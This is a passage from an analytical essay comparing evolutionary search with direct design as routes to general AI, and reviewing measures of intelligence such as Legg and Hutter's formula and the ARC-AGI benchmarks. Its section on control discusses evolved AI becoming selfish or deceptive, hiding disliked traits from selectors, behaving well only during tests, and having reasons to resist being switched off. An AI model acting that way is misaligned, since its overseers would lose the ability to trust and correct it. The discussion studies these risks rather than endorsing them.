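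Turing compared this with evolution. The machine's structure corresponds to hereditary material, changes in the structure correspond to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement takes the place of natural selection. He hoped the process would be faster than evolution, because survival of the fittest is a slow way to measure an advantage. An experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can also think of a change that might fix it, whereas mutations are random.

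Turing's method does not need a complete theory of intelligence, but it does need someone who can roughly diagnose why a machine is failing. Much of the later dispute is about how advanced a machine can become before people can no longer do this. People who favour search think that will happen long before machines reach human-level intelligence, while people who favour design think only human diagnosis can produce such machines in a reasonable time.

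### The case for search

Alastair Channon (1996) argued for evolution in his University of Sussex master's dissertation, *The Evolutionary Emergence route to Artificial Intelligence*, on the grounds that it is difficult to say what intelligence is. He wanted the kind of intelligence that people and ants have, which can deal with new situations, rather than the kind in chess computers. He saw two ways to get it. Engineers could learn enough about intelligence to program it, or they could build a device that outperforms the specification they give it. Channon expected programming to produce plenty of useful software but did not believe it could produce the intelligence he wanted. He therefore favored the second approach and considered evolution its most promising form.

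He then argued against using a fitness function. A fitness function is itself a specification, so if nobody can specify intelligence, any score for it is a guess. Natural evolution has no such score. Behaviours spread when the organisms that have them reproduce, which depends on how those organisms interact with each other and their surroundings. If two species share a food supply and one improves, the other has to improve too or die out, so the standard for survival rises without anyone setting it.

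Channon's main example was a 1987 experiment by Sannier and Goodman. Their simulated creatures lived on a grid with two areas of food, or farms, whose summers alternated. A farm produced less after a season in which creatures had eaten too much of it or neglected it. Each creature inherited rules for moving in one of eight directions, depending on whether there was food nearby. Two ways of life evolved that nobody had specified. Farmers stayed on one farm all year, while nomads travelled between the farms, reaching each in its summer. When the experimenters tested the groups separately, farmers survived without nomads, but nomads died out without farmers to tend the land between visits. The experiment is good evidence that selection without a score can produce behaviour that its programmers did not ask for, but very weak evidence about intelligence, since the creatures only looked for food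 and moved.

Channon also argued for a developmental encoding. New brain structures usually descend from older ones that had a different use, so evolution must be able to copy a structure and change the copy while the original keeps working. A genome cannot list every connection in a large brain, so he concluded that the copying has to happen as the network grows.

The weak point in Channon's argument is the step from "we cannot program intelligence" to "we should evolve it". Gradient training also produces systems that outperform their specifications, such as large language models. The argument therefore supports search rather than programming by hand, but not evolutionary search in particular. Removing the fitness function also doesn't remove the experimenter's influence, because somebody still has to write the rules of the simulated world.

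In *The Case for Evolution in Engineering Brains*, Kenneth Stanley (2013) argued that reproducing the details of real neural organisation may partly require evolution. Researchers who take ideas from the brain usually try to work out its mechanisms and ignore the process that produced them. The one-paragraph abstract of Stanley's talk offers no evidence for his claim, but it is plausible, since a brain contains the results of a great many small adjustments that no designer would think of. However, if a machine can be intelligent without real neural organisation, an engineer can accept the claim and still build one without using evolution.

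### Algorithms that generate AI

Jeff Clune's *AI-GAs* (2019) makes the most detailed case for search. Clune calls the usual approach the manual path and divides it into two phases. Researchers first discover the building blocks of intelligence, such as forms of memory, attention and exploration, and then combine them in one machine. He lists dozens of candidate blocks and expects that many others remain undiscovered.

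Clune thinks people underestimate the second phase. A block may work well with some blocks and badly with others, and a machine with hundreds of interacting black-box parts would be extremely hard to debug. The most ambitious combinations he cites had about six to thirteen blocks. He suggests the full job might need something like the Apollo programme, which would not suit a research culture that rewards small teams for publishing a few papers a year.

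His alternative is an AI-generating algorithm, or AI-GA, which would start from something simple and learn the rest. Like the writers in the previous section, he points out that natural evolution has already done this once. He also argues from the history of machine learning, in which learned solutions have repeatedly replaced hand-made ones. In computer vision, programmers first wrote whole systems by hand, with poor results. They then designed detectors for edges and textures and let an algorithm learn how to use them. From about 2012 they had enough data and computing power for an algorithm to learn the entire system, which worked better. Clune expects the same to happen to the design of networks and learning algorithms.

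An AI-GA would need three components, which Clune calls pillars. One is a search for network architectures, in which an outer program proposes designs, trains a network of each design and keeps the designs that learn well. By 2019 such searches had beaten human designs on CIFAR and ImageNet, two standard tests of image recognition. Clune notes that animal brains consist of many different modules with particular wiring between them, and he finds it daunting to design anything like that by hand.

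Another pillar is meta-learning, or learning the learning algorithm. An outer loop trains a system on many related tasks and rewards it for learning new ones quickly. One family of methods looks for starting weights from which ordinary gradient descent can learn a new task in only a few steps. The other trains a recurrent network that learns through changes in its activity while its weights stay fixed. A recurrent network can in principle carry out any computation, so the search could find a learning method better than any that people know.

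Clune's group also used gradient descent to train networks with Hebbian connections. Each connection had a fixed part, which the outer loop set, and a part that changed with use. In other experiments, some neurons could turn learning on or off elsewhere in the network. This eliminated catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of networks to lose old skills as they learn new ones, but only in small networks on simple problems.

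The remaining pillar, which Clune considers the hardest and least studied, is automatically creating environments to learn in. Playing Go against itself will make a program very good at Go, but it will never teach the program to drive or write poetry. An AI-GA therefore has to invent challenges as well as solve them. His group's first attempt, the Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET), begins with a simulated walking robot on an easy obstacle course. It makes altered copies of the course and keeps those that are neither too hard nor too easy for the current robots. It also tries robots on each other's courses. When a robot had stopped improving on its own course, one from another course often did better there. But POET can only vary the hills, gaps and tree stumps that its programmers provided.

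Nobody knows what score an environment generator should maximise, and Clune says he doesn't either. His favourite idea is to reward environments in which agents trained in earlier environments learn faster than agents starting from scratch, as long as the trained agents still have something to learn.

Clune's case for AI-GAs is the best-developed argument for automated search, but he insists that the approach is not evolutionary. He leaves open whether evolution should run the outer loop, which could also use gradient methods or a statistical search. He also avoids the word "evolutionary" for a tactical reason, since many machine-learning researchers have written off evolutionary methods and might dismiss AI-GAs too.

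Clune thinks an AI-GA is more likely than the manual path to reach general AI first, but he is highly uncertain, and he expects the manual path to produce the more useful systems in the near to middle term. Progress since 2019 does not fit either path very well. Large language models learn a great deal that nobody wrote into them, as he predicted, but people designed the transformer, the training algorithm and the objective. The models also did not require hundreds of separate building blocks. Clune wrote that if a few simple blocks turned out to be enough, this would validate the AI-GA approach, which aims to find such blocks. That makes his forecast hard to test, because the success of simple human designs could count in its favour.

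### Whether builders need to understand intelligence

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since around 2000, attacked this whole attitude in *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* (2008). He had met people who admired neural networks because nobody knew how they solved problems. Yudkowsky replied that ignorance is a fact about the person who is ignorant, so it cannot be what makes a network work. He listed five plans for building AI without understanding it:

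- buy as much computing power as a brain has and run the best available neural network on it;
- wait for the Internet to become complex enough to be intelligent;
- load a computer with a huge number of common-sense facts;
- scan a human brain and copy it neuron by neuron;
- gather a vast amount of computing power and evolve an AI.

He conceded that the last two would eventually work, though evolution might need a computer the size of the Moon or the simulation of a quintillion planets. He objected that all five plans let people feel hopeful without a reason. Alchemists memorised what acids did to various substances and found their work difficult. Chemistry became much easier once people knew about atoms and molecules, and he expected insight to make AI easier in the same way.

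The point about ignorance is correct, but it doesn't refute Channon's argument, because he thought evolution could succeed despite our ignorance rather than because of it. Practical success has also come before theory in other fields. Farmers, for example, improved wheat for thousands of years without knowing about genes.

In the comments on the essay, the economist Robin Hanson warned against overrating insight. He wrote that some systems are a mass of details, and that mastering them requires mastering the details. Yudkowsky answered that whether a compact insight exists is a different question from whether anyone will find it in a reasonable time. That distinction is fair, but someone choosing a research programme needs to answer both questions.

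Another commenter, Jeff, thought Yudkowsky had made evolution look too slow. Citing a textbook by the physicist David MacKay, he wrote that crossover speeds up an evolutionary algorithm in proportion to the square root of the genome's length. For a genome with a million entries, that would be a factor of about a thousand. MacKay's calculation assumes that each gene contributes to fitness independently of the others. In a neural network, the right value for one weight mostly depends on the other weights, so the gain is probably smaller. Yudkowsky replied that he had based his estimate on the history of life on Earth, not on a calculation.

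Later events have counted against any suggestion that builders need insight first. The first plan on Yudkowsky's list roughly describes what AI companies went on to do, though he did not include it among those that would eventually work. He and Nate Soares now say outright that building intelligence does not require understanding it. The page *What makes you think people can build superhuman AI*, on the companion website to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives two examples: gradient descent has produced the recent progress in AI without much understanding of intelligence, and natural selection produced human intelligence without any.

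Yudkowsky has not changed his mind on the separate question of control. In 2008 he wrote that even if someone could build an AI without understanding it, they would have no grounds for predicting that it would behave well. In *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, he and Soares describe present AI as closer to alchemy than to chemistry, and argue that a mature science of intelligence is possible and could help solve the problem of control. They rely mainly on progress researchers have already made, such as defining exactly what makes one hypothesis simpler than another. They also point out that intelligence has regularities. Roughly the same genes that let people chip handaxes also let them build nuclear reactors, so evolution must have found something general rather than a separate trick for each task.

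These are good reasons to think there is something to understand, but they give little evidence of how soon people could understand it. One of their examples of a fully understood AI is Deep Blue, the hand-written program that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Channon set aside this kind of intelligence because he agreed that engineers could program it.

Evolution and gradient training have both produced capable systems that nobody understood, so advocates of designing intelligence directly can no longer argue that search cannot work. Their remaining objections are that search requires too many resources for what it yields and that it produces systems people cannot safely direct.

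### Whether engineers would leave the design to a search

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, makes the first of these objections in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021). AGI stands for artificial general intelligence. He objects to a particular picture of how people will build it, which has three ingredients:

- People write an outer algorithm that searches automatically for an inner algorithm.
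- The outer algorithm does the real design work, so that people look at the result without knowing how it works.
- The inner algorithm is the AGI, and it can think without the outer algorithm running, as a person can answer a question without waiting for the next generation to evolve.

Byrnes is arguing against more than neuroevolution, since the outer algorithm could be evolution or gradient descent. He thinks AGI may well have any two of the ingredients, but not all three. Without the second, for example, people design the learning algorithm and a search only adjusts settings such as the number of layers.

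He prefers to compare the genome with a programmer's source code. In that comparison, engineers do the job that evolution did, a lifetime of learning corresponds to training, and the adult mind corresponds to the trained system.

Byrnes's first argument is that people have always copied nature by designing things directly. Engineers who wanted flying machines studied birds and aerodynamics and built and tested designs, rather than breeding thousands of body shapes and keeping the best fliers. Early robot builders and researchers in artificial photosynthesis worked in much the same way. Moravec had used flight to argue that machine intelligence is possible. Byrnes uses the same example to argue that people are unlikely to build it through evolution.

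These historical comparisons depend heavily on which history someone chooses. The history of flight supports design, while that of computer vision, Clune's example, supports search. Byrnes accounts for both with the rule that automated search is best for algorithms that are quick to run, so that the search can try them millions of times, and too complicated for people to write. An image classifier meets both conditions, since it can run thousands of times a second and has to capture a great many facts about the shapes and colours of objects. A learning algorithm meets neither, since it can occupy a supercomputer for weeks and, Byrnes thinks, rests on a few simple principles, such as that something seen once is likely to appear again.

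The part about running costs is hard to dispute, but the part about simplicity is less secure, and Byrnes's own account of the brain weakens it somewhat. He believes that AGI will probably need several subsystems, as the brain does, for reinforcement learning, replaying memories and other jobs. Each may be simple, and he points out that people have already combined many such parts in AlphaStar, a program that plays the computer game StarCraft. But Clune expected combining the parts to be hard. Byrnes also wrote that, as far as he knew, automated search had produced none of the well-known learning algorithms. Since then, such searches have found learning rules that compete with those designed by people.

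#### The five cases

Byrnes next distinguishes five ways an AGI could come to understand the world. In the first, the system can build up knowledge only while the outer algorithm is running. In the others, the inner algorithm can do so by itself after the outer algorithm has finished.

| Case | Where the system's knowledge comes from | Byrnes's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The outer algorithm keeps updating the system while it is in use | Very plausible, but unlike evolution |
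| 2 | The inner algorithm learns everything from scratch after each change to its design | How the human brain evolved, but too slow for engineers |
| 3 | The inner algorithm learns from scratch at times, but engineers usually carry its knowledge over to the next version | Plausible, but people must design the store of knowledge |
| 4 | People supply the starting knowledge | People must again design the store of knowledge |
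| 5 | The outer algorithm supplies both the starting knowledge and a way to extend it | Like evolution, but unlikely |

Case 1 is how he thinks people learn. Someone working on a hard problem learns something in the first few minutes and uses it in the next few, and the brain does not distinguish between learning and solving. Anyone who wants to leave the design to a search can rule out cases 3 and 4, because people who design the store of knowledge have already designed much of the mind. That leaves cases 2 and 5.

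In case 2, every candidate has to learn about the world from scratch before anyone can judge it. Byrnes guesses that this would take at least weeks or months per candidate, and perhaps more than a year. Any team would look at each result, form a theory and fix the problem rather than wait decades while a program made one small change at a time. The search would get only dozens of bits of information, enough to adjust some settings but far too little to invent a new way of learning.

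A large population makes the search less hopeless. Suppose a laboratory runs 1,000 candidates side by side, gives each a month to learn, and continues for ten years, or 120 generations. If it keeps only the best candidate each time, each choice supplies at most 10 bits of information, because 2¹⁰ is about 1,000. The total is 1,200 bits, or 150 bytes. If the search uses the full ranking of the candidates, the limit rises to about 8,500 bits per generation, or 128 kilobytes over ten years, although noise in the scores would reduce this.

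If a human brain performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, as Carlsmith estimates, the whole project would take about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, somewhat less than Grok 4's training run. A search of that size is feasible, but a month may be too short to distinguish a promising learner from a poor one, and 120 generations are very few. The human genome holds a little under a gigabyte, thousands of times the higher limit, though only some of it concerns the brain.

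In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), Quintin Pope gives another reason to doubt that nested searches are worth the computation they require. Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning, a meta-learning method, used 10 to 40 times as much computation in its inner loop as in its outer loop. Later researchers removed almost all of the inner loop's computation and got about the same performance. Pope concludes that the best way known to use a given amount of computation is to train one large model instead of splitting the computation among millions of small ones.

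Byrnes calls case 5 the weakest link in his argument. In this case, the outer algorithm would have to produce a system that already knows a great deal when it starts and can also keep learning on its own. He sees two difficulties. First, rewarding a system for what it knows can weaken the reward for learning. If training rewards a system for reading a biology textbook and answering questions about it, then the more biology the system already knows, the less it needs to learn from the book. Evolution avoided this problem because a genome is too small to hold much knowledge. Second, engineers would need two different algorithms that can build up an understanding of the world, one that they wrote and one that the search found. Byrnes expects that once they had the first, they would keep running it, which is case 1.

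Large language models now look more like case 5 than Byrnes expected. They start with a huge store of knowledge, and they can take in a new document or work through a long problem without any change to their weights. It is still disputed whether they can extend their knowledge without limit in this way, and Byrnes had pointed to their limited context window as an obstacle. But these models were built by gradient descent, so if case 5 does lead to AGI, Byrnes will have been wrong about the analogy, but evolutionary algorithms will have contributed very little.

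#### The cost of running a black box

His final argument is about the speed of the finished system. Networks with the same architecture make a processor do almost the same operations in the same order, whatever their weights are, because the programmers wrote one general procedure for all of them, while ordinary programs, such as one that sorts a list and one that analyses sound frequencies, use the processor in quite different ways suited to their jobs.

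A search through large recurrent networks can find any algorithm, but it has to express that algorithm in the operations the network provides, which are mostly matrix multiplications. If the algorithm needs a memory, the search may build a clumsy imitation of one out of multiplications instead of using the computer's memory. Byrnes thinks a human-designed version could run several orders of magnitude faster. The speed difference disappears only where the algorithm happens to suit the hardware.

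The argument is sound, but it applies to every large trained network, and developers have accepted the penalty because they cannot write anything as capable by hand. They reduce it by using chips designed for matrix multiplication and by letting language models call ordinary programs for jobs such as arithmetic. The penalty could be worse for evolved brain-like networks, since irregular wiring and spikes suit these chips badly. Natural evolution did not face this penalty because neurons and the algorithms that run on them evolved together.

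### Control and the motives of evolved systems

Byrnes says he has no idea whether a searched or a designed AGI would be easier to make safe. Clune considers AI-GA research, his own proposal, more dangerous than the manual path, because people who assemble a machine piece by piece have more control over its values and probably know more about what each piece does. He concedes that present networks are already so hard to understand that even greater obscurity might make little difference. He also thinks an AI-GA could succeed suddenly, when someone combines the right ingredients with enough computation and only finds out afterwards that it worked.

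Clune's greatest worry about values is that a researcher might copy nature too closely. In a world of ruthless competition, violence and deception can help an agent survive, so selection might produce an AI with those traits even if nobody wanted them. If ruthless worlds were also the quickest way to general AI, some people would have a reason to use them anyway. Clune adds that natural evolution involved immense animal suffering, and asks whether it would be ethical to repeat it in a simulation if simulated creatures could suffer. He published despite these worries because he thought people would eventually take the fastest path and should know its risks.

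Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in 2023 that AI systems will undergo natural selection because they meet the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for it: individuals vary, some variants survive and reproduce better than others, and offspring resemble their parents. Since natural selection usually favours selfish creatures, he expects it to favour selfish AI.

Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, reply that Lewontin's conditions of variation, inheritance and unequal reproduction also hold when people breed animals. Dog breeders have selected many breeds for obedience and low aggression, killing aggressive dogs or keeping them from breeding, and the resulting dogs are not at all selfish. Blind selection, in which nobody chooses which individuals reproduce, usually produces selfishness.

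Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction, and feral if it has escaped that control. By this definition today's AI systems are domesticated, including those that come from evolutionary algorithms, because people decide which systems to copy and release. They warn that domesticated systems can still be dangerous. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could select AI for its ability to kill. They also agree with Hendrycks that AI systems that copied themselves and competed without supervision would be a grave danger.

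This distinction exposes a conflict within the case for evolution, because Channon's solution to the problem of specifying intelligence makes the problem of motives worse. An experimenter with a fitness function is a breeder, but Channon wanted to remove the fitness function because nobody can write a good one for intelligence. Without one, the creatures that spread are those that survive and reproduce, as in the wild. The experimenter still writes the rules and can turn the computer off, but no longer selects for obedience or anything else. Channon's own simulated world, for example, gave every network the means to kill its neighbours.

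Breeders can select only for what they can observe, as Darwin noted in a passage that Boudry and Friederich quote. An AI that knew how people were choosing among systems could therefore hide traits they disliked. Boudry and Friederich reply that it would need a selfish motive to do so, and the origin of that motive is what Hendrycks's argument was supposed to explain. They also see no convincing reason to think that selfishness would build up over many generations without the designers noticing. This answers Hendrycks, but it should not reassure an experimenter much, because a search that rewards good behaviour during tests will also reward a system that behaves well only during tests, however that system came to exist.

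They do not address a separate argument that almost any goal gives a capable system a reason to protect itself, because it cannot achieve the goal if it is switched off. This argument would apply to designed and trained systems as well as evolved ones.

Pope explains why evolution in particular is bad at giving its products the "right" motives. Natural selection favours genes that leave more copies, yet people care about many other things and often use contraception. Selection influenced people's motives only indirectly, by shaping a brain whose own learning system did nearly all of the training. That system responds to pleasure, pain and failed predictions.

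Pope estimates that a brain makes at least two updates per second, or about 1.2 billion in a twenty-year generation, while evolution makes one in that time. Before culture, everything a brain had learned was lost when it died. He calculates that even if people pass on only one part in 10,000 of what they learn, culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution.

To repeat what happened in human evolution, an AI developer would have to create an inner learner whose objective doesn't include what the developer wants, give it around a billion times as much optimisation as the outer process, and let it run without intervening. Pope thinks no sane developer would do that. Gradient training usually works directly on the system that will act, so rewarding a kind of behaviour makes similar behaviour more likely in similar circumstances. He therefore rejects human evolution as evidence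 about the motives of trained AI. He seems right about the analogy, but direct training has its own failures. Clune notes that AI systems routinely surprise researchers by achieving their objectives in unintended ways.

But if Pope is right, his argument counts against evolving brains that learn, since evolving them is the two-level process he describes. Nolfi, Elman and Parisi's foraging creatures are a tiny example. Selection rewarded them for finding food, while their lifetime learning had an objective that did not include finding food. Nothing in the program corrected a creature that learned something useless. This was harmless because learning affected only part of a very small network and the creatures could only move around a grid. With a more capable learner, an experimenter could select for one thing for many generations and get a population that had learned to want another.

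## Why a selection criterion for intelligence is hard to specify

Evolving intelligence requires a way to decide which of two networks is more intelligent. As Channon recognised, nobody can define intelligence, so writing a fitness function for it is difficult, just as programming it is.

Selecting for survival doesn't favour intelligence in particular. Legg and Hutter (2007) remark in *Universal Intelligence* that if success were measured by survival or number of offspring, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth. Anyone who wants to evolve intelligence specifically still needs a criterion for it.

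### Judging without a definition

People recognise many things they cannot define. A dog breeder can pick the calmer of two puppies without a theory of temperament, and Turing relied on an experimenter's judgement in his plan for educating machines. In his better-known test, a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge cannot reliably tell them apart. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, complain that this test dodges the problem of defining intelligence. That isn't obviously a fault for a breeder, who can choose well without a definition.

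The judge has to start choosing between networks long before any of them is recognisably intelligent. No network in the early generations can hold a conversation, so all of them fail, and the judge has to guess which is closest to becoming a mind. People have little to base that guess on, because their experience is almost entirely with finished minds.

Judging is also slow. The modest search described earlier had a million candidates. A judge who spent ten minutes on each and worked 2,000 hours a year would need 83 years to see them all.

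Judges may also reward something other than intelligence. On the website Arena, visitors compare answers from two anonymous language models, and their votes produce a ranking. IT之家's *Arena 公布 2026 年第 42 周 AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese news report, cautions that the votes reflect users' preferences rather than ability in any absolute sense. A population that evolved under such votes would get better at pleasing voters, but might not become more intelligent.

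A language model could now do the judging, saving human time. But the experimenter would then already have a system, built by another method, that can recognise intelligence, and would be selecting for whatever that system rates highly.

### A formula for intelligence in general

Legg and Hutter surveyed psychologists' and AI researchers' definitions of intelligence and condensed them into one phrase, an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent here is anything that chooses actions. After each action, the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. The reward lets an experimenter set a goal without language, as a trainer does by giving a dog a treat.

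Their formula for the intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- E is the set of all environments that a computer can simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in environment μ, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, which means the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it.
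- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit in the shortest program halves it.

There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simple ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. After 2, 4, 6, 8, most people expect 10. The polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58, but anyone who answered 58 in an intelligence test would be marked wrong. Under this weighting, agents that prefer simple explanations do better on average. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts the link between intelligence and performance in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

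A made-up example with three environments shows how the sum works. The fixed game has two buttons, and the same one always gives a reward. In the alternating game, a button gives a reward only if the agent pressed the other one last time. The third environment is chess, which gives a reward for winning. If the shortest programs for these were 3, 5 and 10 bits long (real ones would be much longer), the weights would be 1/8, 1/32 and 1/1,024.

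The table compares four agents. One acts at random, and one plays perfect chess but presses buttons at random. The third is a simple learner that records which button has given rewards, and the fourth is a learner that also remembers its own last action. The last column recalculates the sum for a different programming language, in which the single bit 0 means "play chess" and every other program starts with a 1, so is one bit longer than before.

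| Agent | Reward, fixed | Reward, alternating | Reward, chess | Score | Score in the chess language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.078 | 0.039 |
| Chess specialist | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.079 | 0.539 |
| Simple learner | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.128 | 0.064 |
| Learner with memory | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.141 | 0.070 |

In the first language, playing perfect chess adds only 0.001 to the score of an agent that otherwise acts at random, while having a little memory adds 0.013. Legg and Hutter wanted this result, arguing that Deep Blue should score very low because it fails at games far easier than chess.

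Nobody can compute Υ exactly. Finding K for an environment means ruling out every shorter program, but some of those programs run for ever, and there is no general method for telling which. The sum also has infinitely many terms. Legg and Hutter answer that they offer a definition, not a test, and that mathematicians likewise define a random sequence without being able to confirm that a given sequence is random. This is a fair defence of the definition, but it does not help an experimenter who needs a fitness function that returns a number.

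#### The choice of programming language

The table's last column illustrates a worse problem. K depends on the choice of reference machine, which amounts to a choice of programming language. This choice matters little for measuring complexity alone, because translating programs from one language to another adds a fixed number of bits. But the formula for Υ has those bits in an exponent, so a translation that adds 100 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰.

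Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show how bad this problem can get. Hutter was also one of the two people who proposed the definition they criticise. They consider a machine that gives 99.9 per cent of the weight to a single environment, in which one first action leads to full reward for ever and the other leads to none. Every agent then scores above 0.999 or below 0.001, depending on its first action.

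They also prove more general results about AIXI, a theoretical agent that always takes the action with the highest expected reward under the formula's weights. By construction, AIXI has the highest possible Υ on its own reference machine, but its score on another machine can be almost zero. Conversely, for any computable agent, even one that does nothing, there is a machine on which it scores arbitrarily close to the maximum. The proof uses an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows a chosen rule and withholds all reward permanently once the agent breaks it. If that environment has enough weight, an agent that follows the rule scores close to the maximum.

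Such machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter call them unnatural. But nobody has found a principled way to say which machines are natural. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to derive an answer from how easily machines simulate one another, but the averaging process he used does not converge. One could instead require short translations to and from an accepted machine, though someone would still have to choose that machine.

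#### A version that runs on a computer

Legg and Veness built an approximation that does return a number, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ). They chose BF, a language with eight symbols in which almost any string of symbols is a valid program, and added an instruction that produces random values. Their test works as follows:

1. It generates a program by choosing symbols at random. Short programs come up more often than long ones, which replaces the weighting by complexity.
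2. It treats the program as an environment. The agent's actions are the program's input, and the output supplies a reward between −100 and +100 and an observation.
3. It discards any program that runs for more than 1,000 steps between two actions.
4. It repeats this with thousands of programs and averages the rewards.

They ran each environment twice, reversing all rewards the second time so that an agent acting at random scores zero. They then tested six agents, most of them on 10,000 programs. With 100,000 actions per program, the ranking matched their expectations, with the random agent last, several simple learners in between, and MC-AIXI, a practical approximation of AIXI, first. With fewer actions, MC-AIXI no longer ranked first because its elaborate model of the world took longer to learn.

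This is encouraging, but it shows only that the score agrees with what experts already thought about six simple agents. The researchers also tried only BF and small variations on it as reference machines, and they describe the score's dependence on that choice as perhaps the most worrying problem.

AIQ would be slow as a fitness function for brain-like networks. Testing one candidate on ten thousand programs, with 100,000 actions in each, would take a billion actions, or about three years at ten actions a second. Testing a million candidates, each using Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ operations per second, would take about 10²⁹ operations, roughly 200 times the computation used to train Grok 4.

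It is also unclear whether the winner would resemble a human mind. Legg and Veness looked at some of the programs that serve as environments and found many of those with around 30 symbols incomprehensible. They also mention a related test by Insa-Cabrera and colleagues, in which people did no better in small random environments than a simple learner that fills in a table. Legg and Hutter had suspected something like this, because much of the human brain deals specifically with input from human senses. A population bred on AIQ might become very good at random programs but at little that people care about.

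### Testing how efficiently a system learns

With more practical aims, the AI researcher François Chollet defined intelligence in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) as skill-acquisition efficiency, or how efficiently a system turns its experience and built-in knowledge into skill at tasks it was not prepared for. Skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce almost any amount of it with enough training data or hand-written rules. Deep Blue played superb chess, but its programmers did the learning that produced this skill.

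*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that all of intelligence reduces to it. That seems reasonable, and one good manifestation might be enough for a breeder to select for.

Chollet turned the definition into a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule changes the first grid of each pair into the second, for example by removing everything except the largest shape. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rule differs from puzzle to puzzle, so remembering old answers should not help. ARC-AGI-2 made the puzzles harder for systems that had used a lot of computation to beat the first version.

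ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with small games that come without instructions, so the player must find out by experiment what the controls do and what counts as winning. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced it, measures efficiency by the number of actions a player needs in an unfamiliar game. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the score for each level is

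(human actions ÷ AI actions)²

with a maximum of 1. If a person needs 10 actions and the AI needs 100, the AI gets 1 per cent for that level. The human figure comes from the second-best of ten people who had never played the game.

#### How quickly each version fell

| Version | Released | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | About 20% (2020 competition) | 87.5% (December 2024), 97.5% (July 2026) |
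| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 24% (best entry, 2025 competition) | 90.4% (July 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Below 1% for every leading model | 62.7% or 99.9% (September 2026) |

The first version lasted about five years before OpenAI's o3 scored above 85 per cent. The second lasted less than a year and a half, and the third less than six months, if the higher of its two September results counts. The results come from different test sets and conditions, so the table gives only a rough idea of the pace, but the trend towards shorter times is clear enough.

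In July, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 raised the record on ARC-AGI-3 from 7.8 to 30.2 per cent, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reported. OpenAI, whose GPT-5.6 Sol had held the previous record, then objected that the official test discarded its model's reasoning after every action. With two settings changed, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3 per cent.

This explains why OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has two figures for September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by the foundation that runs the tests, gives 62.7 per cent when the model can carry forward only the notes it writes for itself. The score is 99.9 per cent when OpenAI's own software preserves the model's reasoning between moves, so about 37 points depended on how the software around the model handled its memory.

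*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), published on a small technology news site, gives later figures that need some caution. It reports that four competition teams scored above 85 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 in December, with a best score of 91.25 per cent. On ARC-AGI-3, it reports scores of 100 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra using OpenAI's software and 81.2 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 under the standard conditions.

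#### What a high score leaves open

When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a perfect score would not prove that a system was an artificial general intelligence, and it does not claim that Astra is one. The games have fixed rules, definite goals and no element of chance, so they lack much of the complexity of the real world. The foundation is already planning a successor benchmark.

Efficiency also depends on what the tester counts. With OpenAI's software, one version of Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average, so by that measure it learned faster than people. But the run in which it scored 99.9 per cent cost nearly $19,000, while ARC Prize estimates that the electricity a human brain uses on one game costs less than a tenth of a cent. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) found more than a thousandfold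 difference in efficiency between systems with similar accuracy. A breeder who counts actions will select different networks from one who counts energy, and Chollet's definition of intelligence doesn't settle which to count.

A system can also do well on one kind of puzzle without being generally capable. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises this possibility about the whole ARC-AGI series, and several results support it. Researchers at Duke University wrote special software to help Claude Opus 4.6 with ARC-AGI-3, and the model scored 97.1 per cent on a familiar game and 0 on an unfamiliar one. Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 much less on Witness, a private puzzle test, than on ARC-AGI-3. In one game that combined rules in an unusual way, Opus 5 did worse than Opus 4.8.

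Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a small network trained from scratch on ARC puzzles in about four hours on one processor. The network solved about 76 per cent of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles but only about 17 per cent of those in ARC-AGI-2, and it can only solve such puzzles. Evolution would also find specialists of this kind if they scored well, because a fitness function cannot distinguish general ability from a narrow skill that earns the same score.

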